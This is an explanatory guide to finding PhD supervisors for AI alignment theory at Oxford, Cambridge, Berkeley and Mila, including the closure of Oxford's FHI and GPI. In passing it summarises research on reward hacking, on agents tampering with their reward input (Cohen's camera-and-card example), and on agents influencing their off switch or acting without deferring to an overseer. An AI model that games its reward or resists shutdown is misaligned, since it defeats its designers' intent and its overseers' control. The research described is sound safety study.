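Part of the difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, take any function Φ of the state, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. Adding

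γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change which policies are optimal. Watching an agent that always acts optimally can never reveal which of the two rewards it has. Skalse worked out exactly how much ambiguity is left under each of the most common models of how behaviour depends on reward.

People also don't behave as those models assume. Someone may take the long way home because they like the walk or because they don't know the short cut, and an algorithm that assumes perfect planning will infer that they like the walk. Skalse gave necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person's behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred reward is wrong. A paper he wrote on this with Abate won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

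Skalse proved nearly all of the theorems alone and the rest with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. He credits Abate with supervising the research and commenting on the writing, and Abate co-authored four of the five main papers behind the thesis. During these years, Skalse also published a decision theory paper on reinforcement learning in Newcomblike environments with James Bell, Linda Linsefors and Caspar Oesterheld. It isn't one of the thesis's main papers, and Abate isn't an author.

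In August 2026, Abate's Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV) described its field as safe AI and assured autonomy, and its methods as formal verification and optimal control. His Future of Life Institute profile, *Prof. Alessandro Abate*, lists inverse reinforcement learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning among his interests relevant to existential safety. He should be a ninth name beside the eight. He is a strong match for a thesis proving theorems about rewards, but a weaker one for a thesis on embedded agency.

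Abate also supervised Lewis Hammond, together with Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Hammond describes his research as safety in multi-agent systems, drawing on game theory, machine learning and verification. In a delegation game, several people each hand their decisions to an AI agent. The results can be bad because an agent's goals differ from its owner's, or because agents that serve their owners faithfully fail to cooperate with each other. The topic matches Wooldridge's work as well as Abate's, since Wooldridge has spent much of his career on multi-agent systems.

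The department has continued to admit theory students. Skalse's co-author Matthew Farrugia-Roberts became a doctoral student there in 2024, according to his University of Oxford page. He lists his main interest as the foundations of intelligence, learning and computation, and he had already worked at CHAI, at Timaeus and in David Krueger's lab in Cambridge. His case suggests that successful applicants may have a lot of research experience.

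Funding also comes from outside the alignment field. *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a record from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, describes a computer science DPhil on how to specify a reward that captures exactly what designers want. The topic is close to Skalse's, although the student could treat it as theory or as engineering.

#### Statistics

Ryan Carey took his doctorate in statistics. His *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) uses causal graphs to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do. One part is about when an observation is material, meaning that the agent could achieve higher expected utility with it than without it. An optimal agent has no need to use an immaterial observation. It would be useful to tell from the graph alone, before anyone builds the agent, whether an observation is material. Carey showed that in many graphs where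 the best existing test couldn't rule materiality out, the observation can be material.

In another part, about a shutdown game, Carey proved that an AI system is guaranteed not to harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. In Berkeley's off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers because it is unsure what the person wants. On his website, Carey warns that even systems that try to learn a person's goals may fail to follow instructions.

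Carey's supervisor was Robin Evans. As of January 2026, the University of Oxford's *Professor Robin Evans* lists him as professor of statistical science and deputy head of department. He studies multivariate models such as Bayesian networks, with applications in epidemiology, medicine and the social sciences. He doesn't mention AI safety among his interests on that page, so a student searching for an alignment supervisor would be unlikely to find him. But Carey's thesis needed someone who could check arguments about causal graphs, and Evans is an excellent match for that.

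It is unclear whether Evans wants another student like Carey, who arrived with unusual experience. Carey had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and an intern at DeepMind and OpenAI, and he co-founded a working group on causal incentives. A student without such a group would have fewer people to tell them whether their research questions were worth asking.

#### Engineering and philosophy

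Jakob Foerster, an associate professor in the engineering department, works on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Jakub Grudzien Kuba, now a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked with him at Oxford on "mirror learning", a theory of how reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy, so Foerster has guided mathematical work at least once. Michael Osborne supervised Michael Cohen's doctoral research on when advanced agents would escape human control. Philip Torr is also in the department but is better known for computer vision.

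The Faculty of Philosophy is the natural place for a thesis like MacAskill's. Hilary Greaves, who has published on decision theory and moral uncertainty, is probably the first person to ask. A student whose thesis also contains regret bounds could ask for a second supervisor in computer science or statistics.

#### Getting a particular supervisor

Even an applicant whom Abate wants may not get him as a supervisor. The University of Oxford said on its computer science DPhil course page in February 2025 that the department allocates supervisors and can't always give incoming students the person they prefer. This matters more in alignment theory than in most fields, because the next-best supervisor may know nothing about the topic. An applicant should get the professor's agreement in writing if possible, and ask how the department usually treats such agreements.

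Groups don't always keep their notices current. In October 2025, OATML, an Oxford machine learning group, was still showing dates for 2025–26 entry. According to its *How to Apply*, the deadline for most scholarships had passed, and applications without funding were open until 4 March 2025. The group encouraged people who needed funding to apply anyway.

A newer route at Oxford is a studentship at AIMS CDT, the university's doctoral training centre for autonomous intelligent machines and systems. *Fully Funded 4 Year Doctoral Studentship* offers full fees and a stipend for a project with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with a policy supervisor from the Initiative as joint supervisor. The project is on technical AI governance, which is further from alignment theory than it sounds. It would suit someone who wants to work on problems such as verifying compliance with rules much better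 than someone who wants to prove theorems about agents.

Skalse's later career is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that such a thesis leads nowhere. He ran a start-up and then became a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety, according to *Joar Skalse* (King's College London).

### Cambridge

Cambridge has no supervisor who is as clear a match as Russell or Abate. It had one until 2024, when David Krueger left.

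Krueger was an assistant professor in the Department of Engineering and ran a lab on AI safety. Most of its work was on deep learning, but he also took part in theory. The first of the five main papers behind Skalse's thesis is *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which Skalse wrote with Krueger, Nikolaus Howe and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Let J₁(π) be how well a policy π does on the true reward and J₂(π) how well it does on a proxy, such as a score that designers use because they can't measure what they really want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

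J₂(π′) > J₂(π) but J₁(π′) < J₁(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy increases it but lowers the true reward. If the agent can choose any randomised policy, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are the trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. This result doesn't establish how likely training is to find a bad policy. A student who wanted to work on that question in Cambridge in 2022 had an obvious potential supervisor.

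Krueger then moved to the Université de Montréal, where he had done his own doctorate. It isn't clear how many of his doctoral students followed him and how many stayed in Cambridge with a new supervisor. Farrugia-Roberts had been a research assistant in the lab rather than a doctoral student, so he was free to go elsewhere and chose Timaeus and then Oxford.

The professors who remain in engineering could supervise the mathematics of some topics. The department's machine learning group, which includes Carl Rasmussen and Richard Turner, is strong in probabilistic modelling. Austin Tripp wrote his doctorate in that group on machine learning for molecules and, as an intern at CHAI, worked on how human preferences change over time. An internship like this is a sensible way to enter the field, but it means writing the thesis on something else. In computer science, Ferenc Huszár has worked on deep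 learning theory and causal inference, and might be open to supervising a thesis on how systems generalise.

Cambridge's philosophy faculty used to be one of the best places in the world for the kind of decision theory that interests alignment researchers. Arif Ahmed wrote a book-length defence of evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. This view recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed moved to England's higher education regulator in 2023. Huw Price, who wrote on the same questions and helped found both of Cambridge's research centres on the future of AI, has retired from his chair. Others in the faculty may still be able to supervise decision theory, but neither Ahmed nor Price is now a reason to apply there.

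The two centres at Cambridge are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Most of their research is on policy, ethics and risk assessment, although their names attract students who want to work on alignment. Students apply to a department or faculty, and its degree committee appoints the supervisor. Whether someone at a centre can be the supervisor of record therefore depends on their post and on the committee. Until the committee confirms this, it is safest to treat centre staff as possible co-supervisors and also look for a professor in engineering, computer science or philosophy.

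Cambridge could still be a good choice for someone who already has a project and strong outside mentors, and mainly needs a mathematician or philosopher to hold the work to the standards of their subject. It is a poor choice for anyone who expects to join an existing alignment theory group.

### Mila

Krueger is now at Mila, as is Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and among the best known to work on AI safety. Neither works mainly on theory. A student of alignment theory would therefore find much more interest in alignment at Mila than at Cambridge, but perhaps no more expertise in agent foundations.

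According to CHAI's September 2026 list, Krueger is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, and his group works on deep learning, alignment, safety and policy. He is particularly interested in reward modelling and reward gaming, which continue his work with Skalse. He also wants to understand how deep learning generalises, especially through what he calls "empirical theory", which presumably means looking for general laws by experiment as well as by proof. A thesis on hackable rewards would fit well. A student planning one on logical uncertainty, which would fit much less well, should ask who else could read it.

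Krueger also spends time on public policy, including work outside machine learning that might reduce the risk of human extinction. That may suit students who share these concerns, but they should find out how often he meets his doctoral students and whether anyone else in the group works with proofs.

In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, and stepped down as Mila's scientific director. LawZero aims to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. He has kept his professorship, so he could still be a supervisor of record, but his job titles don't show whether he is taking new students or how much time he has for them.

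LawZero's agenda includes theory. A system that only predicts has to weigh many possible explanations of the same data, and it would be useful to prove that it will rarely classify a harmful action as safe. Bengio, Russell and Abate also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Skalse, Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley and 12 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes systems with a model of the world, a mathematical specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system's actions meet the specification. A student could write a thesis on any of the three parts. The specification is probably the hardest, because it has to define harm mathematically.

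LawZero could make Bengio a better supervisor for some students, since it employs researchers who work on his safety agenda full time and could help from week to week. But it could make him a worse one for a student whose ideas conflict with the Scientist AI plan, for example someone who thinks a powerful predictor will inevitably acquire goals, because that student would depend on a supervisor who has built an organisation on the opposite view. Anyone who gets an interview with him should ask whether the thesis has to fit LawZero's plans and who would read drafts when he is travelling.

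A student interested in learning theory should also consider researchers at Mila who don't work on safety. Farahmand works on the theory of reinforcement learning, and Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal works on learning in games. Either would be competent to supervise a student proving theorems about how agents learn, if willing to accept alignment as the motivation.

Theses at Mila cover a wide range of topics. Alan Chan was in the final year of a machine learning doctorate there in April 2025, and GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, said his work was about infrastructure for managing how AI agents interact with the world. This is evidence that Mila students can write on unusual safety topics, but not that they can write on theory, and Chan's subject needs very different skills from Skalse's.

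On Mila's form for supervision requests, someone interested in rewards could reasonably put Krueger first and a learning theorist second.

### The four places compared

A supervisor counts as a topic match in the table if their own work covers at least one of the kinds of theory in the next column. Evans is listed only for causal models. A professor in the table may not have a place to offer.

| Place | Departments | Supervisors with topic match | Kind of theory | Latest word on admissions |
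| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley | EECS; philosophy for formal work on rationality | Russell, Haghtalab | Assistance games, learning theory, combining preferences | CHAI discusses supervision only after admission (November 2025) |
| Oxford | Computer science, statistics, engineering, philosophy | Abate, Wooldridge, Evans, Greaves | Learning rewards from behaviour, multi-agent games, causal incentives, decision theory | Computer science allocates supervisors and can't always meet preferences (February 2025) |
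| Cambridge | Engineering, computer science, philosophy | No clear match since Krueger left | Probabilistic modelling, generalisation | Ask the department, and confirm whether centre staff can supervise |
| Mila | Computer science at the Université de Montréal, or a partner university | Krueger, Bengio, Farahmand | Reward hacking, safe prediction, reinforcement learning theory | Request form open 15 October to 1 December; Farahmand had one or two places for 2025–26 |

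## How the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute affected supervision at Oxford

Students of alignment theory at Oxford probably lost no supervisors of record when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024. They did lose scholarships, experienced researchers to talk to, and peers with similar interests, but most of these had gone by the end of 2022. For a thesis in decision theory, the closure of a neighbouring institute in 2025 may matter more.

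### What FHI gave doctoral students

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Anders Sandberg, who was a senior researcher there, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI made its first technical AI safety hires in 2011 and 2012 and peaked at about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

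FHI didn't admit doctoral students itself. Under the scholarship programme it launched in 2018, candidates first applied to an Oxford department. After the departments made their offers, FHI invited the candidates they recommended to apply for a scholarship. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, there were up to eight scholarships for 2019/20. Each came with full funding, office space at FHI and a chance to join the institute's activities.

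A longer version of the notice, *Future of Humanity Institute DPhil Scholarships for Home/EU or Overseas Students* (2018), survives on a blog that reposts scholarship announcements. In it, FHI promised to cover university fees and at least £19,000 a year in living costs for the whole course, and to provide seminars, working groups and mentorship from its researchers. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt coordinated the programme.

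According to the same notice, a scholar's supervisor didn't have to be attached to FHI. No Oxford or FHI page seems to repeat this, but it fits the procedure on Oxford's page, because the departments made their offers before FHI chose anyone.

The Future of Humanity Institute later offered up to six scholarships for 2021/22, according to its home page. It probably also offered some for 2020/21, but the number isn't clear.

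Some students were affiliated with FHI but not funded by it. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* announced that Ondrej Bajgar would start a doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines and systems, funded by DeepMind and the UK's engineering research council, and that FHI had made him a "DPhil affiliate". Lewis Hammond, who worked on delegation games, had the same title, according to the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond*.

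### The freeze and the closure

FHI wasn't short of money when its decline began. In July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended awards of up to £13.4 million over three years. According to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, this was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, and part of it would pay for up to eight graduate students. The donor committed £6 million immediately and made the rest conditional on hiring.

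The total committed had reached $12.3 million by January 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. But Sandberg writes that a large part of the award remained unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity to hire people and then froze hiring.

In February 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $939,263 for new DPhil positions. That is about £720,000 at $1.30 to the pound, which would pay for about seven three-year doctorates if fees and living costs came to £35,000 a year per student.

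| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy recommends up to £13.4 million |
| October 2019 | First DPhil intake with FHI scholarships on offer |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy recommends $939,263 for DPhil positions |
| Late 2020 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising |
| August 2021 | Cotton-Barratt resigns |
| October 2021 | Last DPhil intake for which FHI is known to have offered scholarships |
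| June 2022 | FHI's headcount is back at its 2017 level |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

The freeze had exceptions. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that it was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. Open Philanthropy also made a $3.1 million grant, labelled 2021, for FHI's early-career researchers, paid through the university. The 2021/22 scholarships may have been unaffected because doctoral students aren't employees and the money had arrived before the freeze.

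The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the university have explained the closure differently. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers.

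Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it. He also said the university had denied that the closure was linked to a racist email he wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023. The university suspended him while it investigated the email and let him return that August.

Some former FHI staff think the institute was partly to blame for its closure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that being uncooperative constantly caused FHI serious problems. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes in his history that FHI invested too little in its relationship with the Faculty.

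These accounts differ on who was at fault, but they all describe a quarrel over administration. None mentions doctoral supervision or an objection to research on AI alignment. An applicant to computer science or statistics therefore has little reason to think Oxford would be hostile to the topic.

### Supervisors of record

FHI's researchers could not easily be supervisors of record, because the Humanities Division's rules favour permanent staff and FHI employed its researchers on fixed-term contracts. The four known theory theses with some connection to FHI (by Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond, Ryan Carey and Michael Cohen) all had supervisors in computer science, statistics or engineering.

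Cohen's supervisor, Michael Osborne, is a partial exception, since Sandberg counts him among the FHI staff who gave evidence to Parliament. He also worked with Carl Frey on the automation of jobs in a programme that grew out of FHI's work. But his post was in engineering, so it didn't depend on FHI.

Four theses are a small sample, and they are the easiest ones to find. Bostrom, who was a professor, and other members of FHI may also have supervised students in philosophy. Even so, it is hard to name a student of alignment theory who lost a supervisor of record in April 2024.

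However, Oxford may have lost a future supervisor in Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 and is now at Charles University in Prague. He is one of the eight professors left after sorting the two public lists, and he might have stayed in Oxford if FHI had been able to offer him a secure post.

### Michael Cohen's doctorate

Cohen's thesis is a good test because it is clearly alignment theory and he had several sources of help. He deposited it in July 2023, nine months before the closure, so he probably wrote most of it during the freeze.

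*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) starts from the worry that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would interfere with the process that supplies its reward. Cohen explained the problem in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, using an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that the reward comes from the number on the box or from whatever the camera sees. If the second is right, the agent can get a very high reward by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

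Cohen's remedy is to make the agent pessimistic. Let V(π, m) be the reward that a policy π can expect if m is the right model of the world, and let w(m) be the probability the agent gives to m. An ordinary Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest average,

Σ w(m) · V(π, m).

A pessimistic agent considers a set M of plausible models and chooses the policy with the best worst case, which is the highest value of

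min V(π, m) over all m in M.

For example, suppose a new plan is worth 10 under a model with probability 0.95 and −100 under a model with probability 0.05, while copying a human mentor is worth 2 under both. The new plan averages 4.5, so the ordinary agent adopts it. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, −100 and 2, and copies the mentor, as long as M includes the unlikely model.

Cohen proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent, trained with a mentor's help, would probably avoid causing any given new event that the mentor would never cause. He also proved that if an event is unlikely when a human demonstrator acts, there is a limit on how likely it can be when an agent that learns by imitating the demonstrator acts.

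Both agents are idealised, and a practical version would need a way to measure its own uncertainty without much computation. The last part of the thesis therefore gives a faster method for Gaussian processes, a standard way to estimate an unknown function and the uncertainty about it. The usual computation takes time proportional to n³ for n data points, and Cohen's takes time proportional to n log n. With 10,000 data points, n³ is a trillion and n log₂ n is about 130,000, although the real saving also depends on constants omitted from these formulas.

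The publications listed on ML Anthology's *Cohen, Michael K* page suggest who helped with each part. Cohen wrote the pessimism paper (2020) with Marcus Hutter, and the imitation paper (2022) with Hutter and Neel Nanda. Hutter, who is known for a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, was based outside Oxford. Osborne co-wrote the Gaussian process paper (2022) and also wrote the paper on reward tampering with Cohen and Hutter, so he engaged with the alignment argument as well as the statistics.

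| What Cohen needed | Where it seems to have come from | Did it depend on FHI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor of record | Osborne, in engineering | No |
| Guidance on the safety theorems | Mainly Hutter | No |
| Guidance on Gaussian processes | Osborne | No |
| Colleagues and seminars in Oxford | FHI, at least in part | Yes |
| Funding | Unclear | Possibly |
| A job afterwards | Stuart Russell, at CHAI in Berkeley | Perhaps through contacts |

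Cohen went on to a postdoc with Russell, and by 2025 had published with him, Hutter and Yoshua Bengio. So a student in his position could probably write much the same thesis at Oxford today. Finding a collaborator like Hutter would be the hard part. A student who arrived without one would have depended far more on the people at FHI.

### Guidance and company

FHI had a lot to offer such a student. *Open Positions at FHI* describes an AI alignment fellowship that brought researchers to Oxford for three months or more to work on the theory or design of human-aligned AI. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018. Those pictured include Skalse, years before he finished his thesis, and Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI.

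FHI also prepared people for a doctorate. Its Research Scholars Programme gave junior researchers two years to become familiar with a new field, and the DPhil scholars could take part in it. Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* describes the aim as teaching people to choose projects for their long-term effects. The first group to leave had ten scholars, including Bajgar, who went on to the doctorate, and Chris van Merwijk, who joined FHI's own AI safety team.

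Bajgar's later work is close to alignment theory. Like Skalse, he studied how to infer rewards from behaviour, but he concentrated on computing the answer efficiently. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With γ as the discount again, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Getting from Q to r takes one subtraction, but getting from r to Q means solving a whole planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes searching mainly among possible values of Q and working out the rewards from them.

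This kind of preparation mattered because Oxford's supervisors seem to have left most of the ideas about alignment to their students. Carey had worked at FHI, and Skalse had taken part in its discussions. If FHI helped these students arrive with a good question, its closure makes it more important for later students to find a supervisor whose research closely matches their topic.

However, FHI had stopped being much help well before 2024. Cotton-Barratt, whom the notice names as a mentor for the DPhil scholars, left in August 2021. When the operations manager Tanya Singh left in June 2022, FHI had as many staff as in 2017, and senior researchers were coming into the office less often. Ough writes that the seminars were tailing off by late 2022. Hammond told Ough it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

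In March 2024, a university IT worker told Hammond that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. Hammond lost his office that day, but anyone who began a doctorate in 2022 or later had already missed most of what FHI used to offer.

Few of FHI's best-known researchers can now supervise at Oxford. The table combines Ough's November 2024 account with the posts already mentioned. "Only from outside" means that the person would need to be an external mentor, or a co-supervisor the university had agreed to appoint.

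| Researcher | Where they went | Could they supervise an Oxford DPhil? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Osborne | Engineering, Oxford | Yes, if he has a place |
| Toby Ord | Oxford Martin School, working on AI governance | It depends on his post |
| Jan Kulveit | Charles University | Only from outside |
| Stuart Armstrong | A start-up working on safe AI | Only from outside |
| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | Only from outside |
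| Jan Leike | Anthropic | Only from outside |

Armstrong's departure is probably the greatest loss for alignment theory. He worked on technical AI safety at FHI from 2011 and co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a paper on how to stop a learning agent from resisting interruption. While he was there, students could ask him about a proof in person.

Oxford has newer groups that students can join. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which is also connected with the Faculty of Philosophy, gives the title of Affiliated Student to Oxford students who take a continuing part in its community, according to its page *Meet our research team*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's DPhil affiliates include Michael Chen, an engineering student who also advises AI companies on safety policies at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Michael Chen*).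 These groups suit students interested in ethics or policy, but a student stuck on a theorem will probably get more help from a research group like Abate's.

### Scholarships

The scholarships are the clearest loss, since nothing at Oxford has replaced them on the same scale. But only a few can have gone to students of alignment theory. Applicants could come from any of 70 degree programmes, and Sandberg recalls scholars in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Skalse is the only one in alignment theory whose FHI funding is well documented.

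By a rough estimate, FHI paid for about one student of alignment theory a year. The two rounds of known size offered at most 14 scholarships, and FHI had a weak preference for four areas: global priorities and macrostrategy, AI strategy, AI safety, and biotechnology risks. If a quarter of the scholarships went to AI safety, and half of those to theory, FHI paid for just under two such students in the two rounds. It may have filled fewer places than it advertised, which would lower the figure.

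One funded student a year is still a lot in this field. Under the assumptions used earlier, the eight professors on the sorted lists have only 1.6 places a year between them for alignment theory. But FHI's scholarships didn't create any supervisors, and each scholar took up a place in an Oxford department. Some would have come to Oxford anyway with other funding, as Bajgar did.

It isn't clear what happened to the scholars who were partway through their degrees when FHI closed in April 2024. According to the 2019/20 notice, funding would last for the duration of the course, and those students were registered with their departments, so they could in principle carry on. Skalse's thesis is dated 2025, so at least one FHI-funded student finished after the closure.

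The scholarships seem to have closed to new applicants after the 2021 intake. FHI's page of open positions mentioned "a small number" of them without giving a year, so there may have been a later round.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Writing about FHI in November 2024, Ough pointed out that a similar institute in the same Faculty, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), had survived. He described it as less zany and more academically legible. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gives no reason for the closure in its account of its history.

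GPI studied how to do the most good, and decision theory was one of its main subjects. Its list of publications includes several papers that could have been chapters of a thesis in alignment theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Treutlein and three colleagues considered an altruistic agent who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its choice causes. Suppose that N similar agents will probably choose as this one does, and that evidential decision theory counts a gain of G for each of them. If causal decision theory sees a loss of L from the same choice, and p is the agent's confidence in evidential decision theory, the agent should follow the evidential recommendation when

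p · N · G > (1 − p) · L.

With G equal to L and a thousand similar agents, a confidence of 1% is enough. The argument assumes that the two theories' stakes can be compared on one scale, which MacAskill also needed to assume in his thesis.

Elliott Thornley, another GPI philosopher, worked on the shutdown problem. He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses their off switch, even when they have to give something up to do so. As a solution, he proposed an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so has no reason to give anything up to change the length. A student who wanted to write on this in 2024 could have talked to him in Oxford.

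In February 2025, the staff page of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) listed four research scholars: Daniel Gallagher and Patrick Williamson as Parfit Scholars, and John Mazlich and Michael Wulfsohn as Atkinson Scholars. The Parfit award was presumably for philosophy and the Atkinson for economics, since GPI named its lectures in those subjects after Derek Parfit and Tony Atkinson. There doesn't seem to be any public information about the four students' funding after July 2025. As with FHI's scholars, GPI's closure wouldn't in itself have ended their registration with the university.

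Oxford kept its main supervisor in decision theory, Hilary Greaves, when GPI closed. By February 2025 she was only an affiliate of GPI and was a professor at both Oxford and the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, so a prospective student should ask how much of the year she spends in Oxford. Two other affiliates, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, had become assistant professors at Vanderbilt University, so some of GPI's expertise is now available to students in the United States.

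For a thesis in decision theory, losing GPI is probably worse than losing FHI. GPI was still publishing on the subject in its last year, whereas FHI had been in decline for more than three years before it closed. GPI's closure would barely affect a student of learning theory.

### What the Institute for Ethics in AI offers

Oxford's closest current equivalent to FHI's scholarships is at the Institute for Ethics in AI. The Institute offered up to two fully funded scholarships for students starting in 2026/27, according to its *DPhil Scholarships*, and had awarded two for the year before. As at FHI, applicants could come from any discipline and needed a department to put them forward, but their research had to take a humanities-based approach that fitted the Institute's priorities.

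That condition rules out most alignment-relevant learning theory. A thesis consisting of regret bounds wouldn't qualify, and neither would most of Cohen's thesis. A thesis like MacAskill's on moral uncertainty might, particularly if it dealt with how an AI system should act under uncertainty about what people value. Whether a thesis on agent foundations qualified would depend on how the student presented it.

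The University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Scholarship* describes an earlier, even narrower award for 2024/25 on AI, human rights and democracy, which required the student to work under the Institute's director, John Tasioulas. The later notice has no such condition, so a student can look for a better topic match among Oxford's other supervisors.

Students on the 2026/27 scholarships start in October 2026, so anyone applying now needs to ask whether the Institute will offer any for 2027/28. They should also ask their intended department whether it would nominate a candidate for a thesis in alignment theory, because the Institute considers only candidates whom a department has nominated.

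## Finding a supervisor who does not work on alignment

A student who can't get a place with an alignment theorist can often write much the same thesis under someone in a neighbouring field. Ryan Carey did this at Oxford with the statistician Robin Evans. Far more professors work in neighbouring fields than on alignment, so this is probably the most realistic route for most students. The risk is that the thesis slowly turns into an ordinary one in the supervisor's field.

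Sorting the public lists left eight professors, but only seven are now available. Daniel Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at the nonprofit Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

### Restating the problem

The student should start from the main claim the thesis would try to prove, and ask who could find a mistake in the proof. If the claim is that some agent's regret grows slowly, a learning theorist could do this, even if the theorem is motivated by alignment. It also helps to see how others have matched their problems to fields. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists the fields behind an agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, including game theory, decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief).

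The next step is to find who supervises that subject. Lists of finished theses are more useful for this than lists of research interests. In April 2024, the University of Melbourne page *Dr Daniel MURFET* listed his interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories, so a search for "AI alignment" would have missed him, even though Timaeus had already announced him as its research director.

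Then the student has to state the problem in a form the field already studies. The table gives six examples.

| Alignment question | How another field might put it | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will a machine let a person switch it off? | When does an agent prefer to get free information before acting? | Philosophy, economics |
| Will AI agents that understand each other cooperate? | Which outcomes are equilibria when players submit programs that read each other's code? | Game theory |
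| What would an agent with unlimited computing power do? | How does a Bayesian agent behave with a prior over all computable environments? | Algorithmic information theory |
| Can a model's behaviour change suddenly during training? | When does a Bayesian posterior move from one region of parameters to another? | Statistics, geometry |
| Can a safety proof apply to an agent that could really run? | Is there a rich class of hypotheses for which planning takes polynomial time? | Computational learning theory |
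| Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does? | Which theories can prove that their own theorems are true? | Logic |

The wording of a thesis idea can decide whether a professor takes it seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from around the end of 2025, gives examples of claims on the forum LessWrong that put established academics off. One is that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Yet Caspar Oesterheld stated a closely related question as a problem about programs and published theorems on it in the academic journal *Theory and Decision*.

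At a panel that AI Safety Support hosted on 7 November 2021, four doctoral students gave advice on approaching professors. Rachel Freedman suggested checking whether the professor accepts emails before admission, then presenting one's interests as an extension of the professor's recent work. Pablo Moreno advised working out why the professor's papers matter. Stephen Casper recommended being as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence. A student interested in programs that read each other's code might use trading algorithms as an example.

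### Decision theory in philosophy departments

In the off-switch game, the robot does at least as well by waiting for a person's verdict as by acting at once. The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967, that someone who maximises expected utility never loses on average by looking at free evidence before choosing. Any philosopher who teaches Good's theorem could check a thesis chapter on the off-switch game.

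Sven Neth, who took his doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley, used this connection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He argued that an AI system might not value learning, and that waiting might not reveal what the person really prefers. The second point is easy to put in numbers. In the earlier example (+10 with probability 0.6, −10 with probability 0.4), acting was worth 2. If the overseer makes the wrong call with probability q, waiting is worth

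0.6 · 10 · (1 − q) − 0.4 · 10 · q = 6 − 10q.

The robot therefore prefers to act without asking once q is above 0.4.

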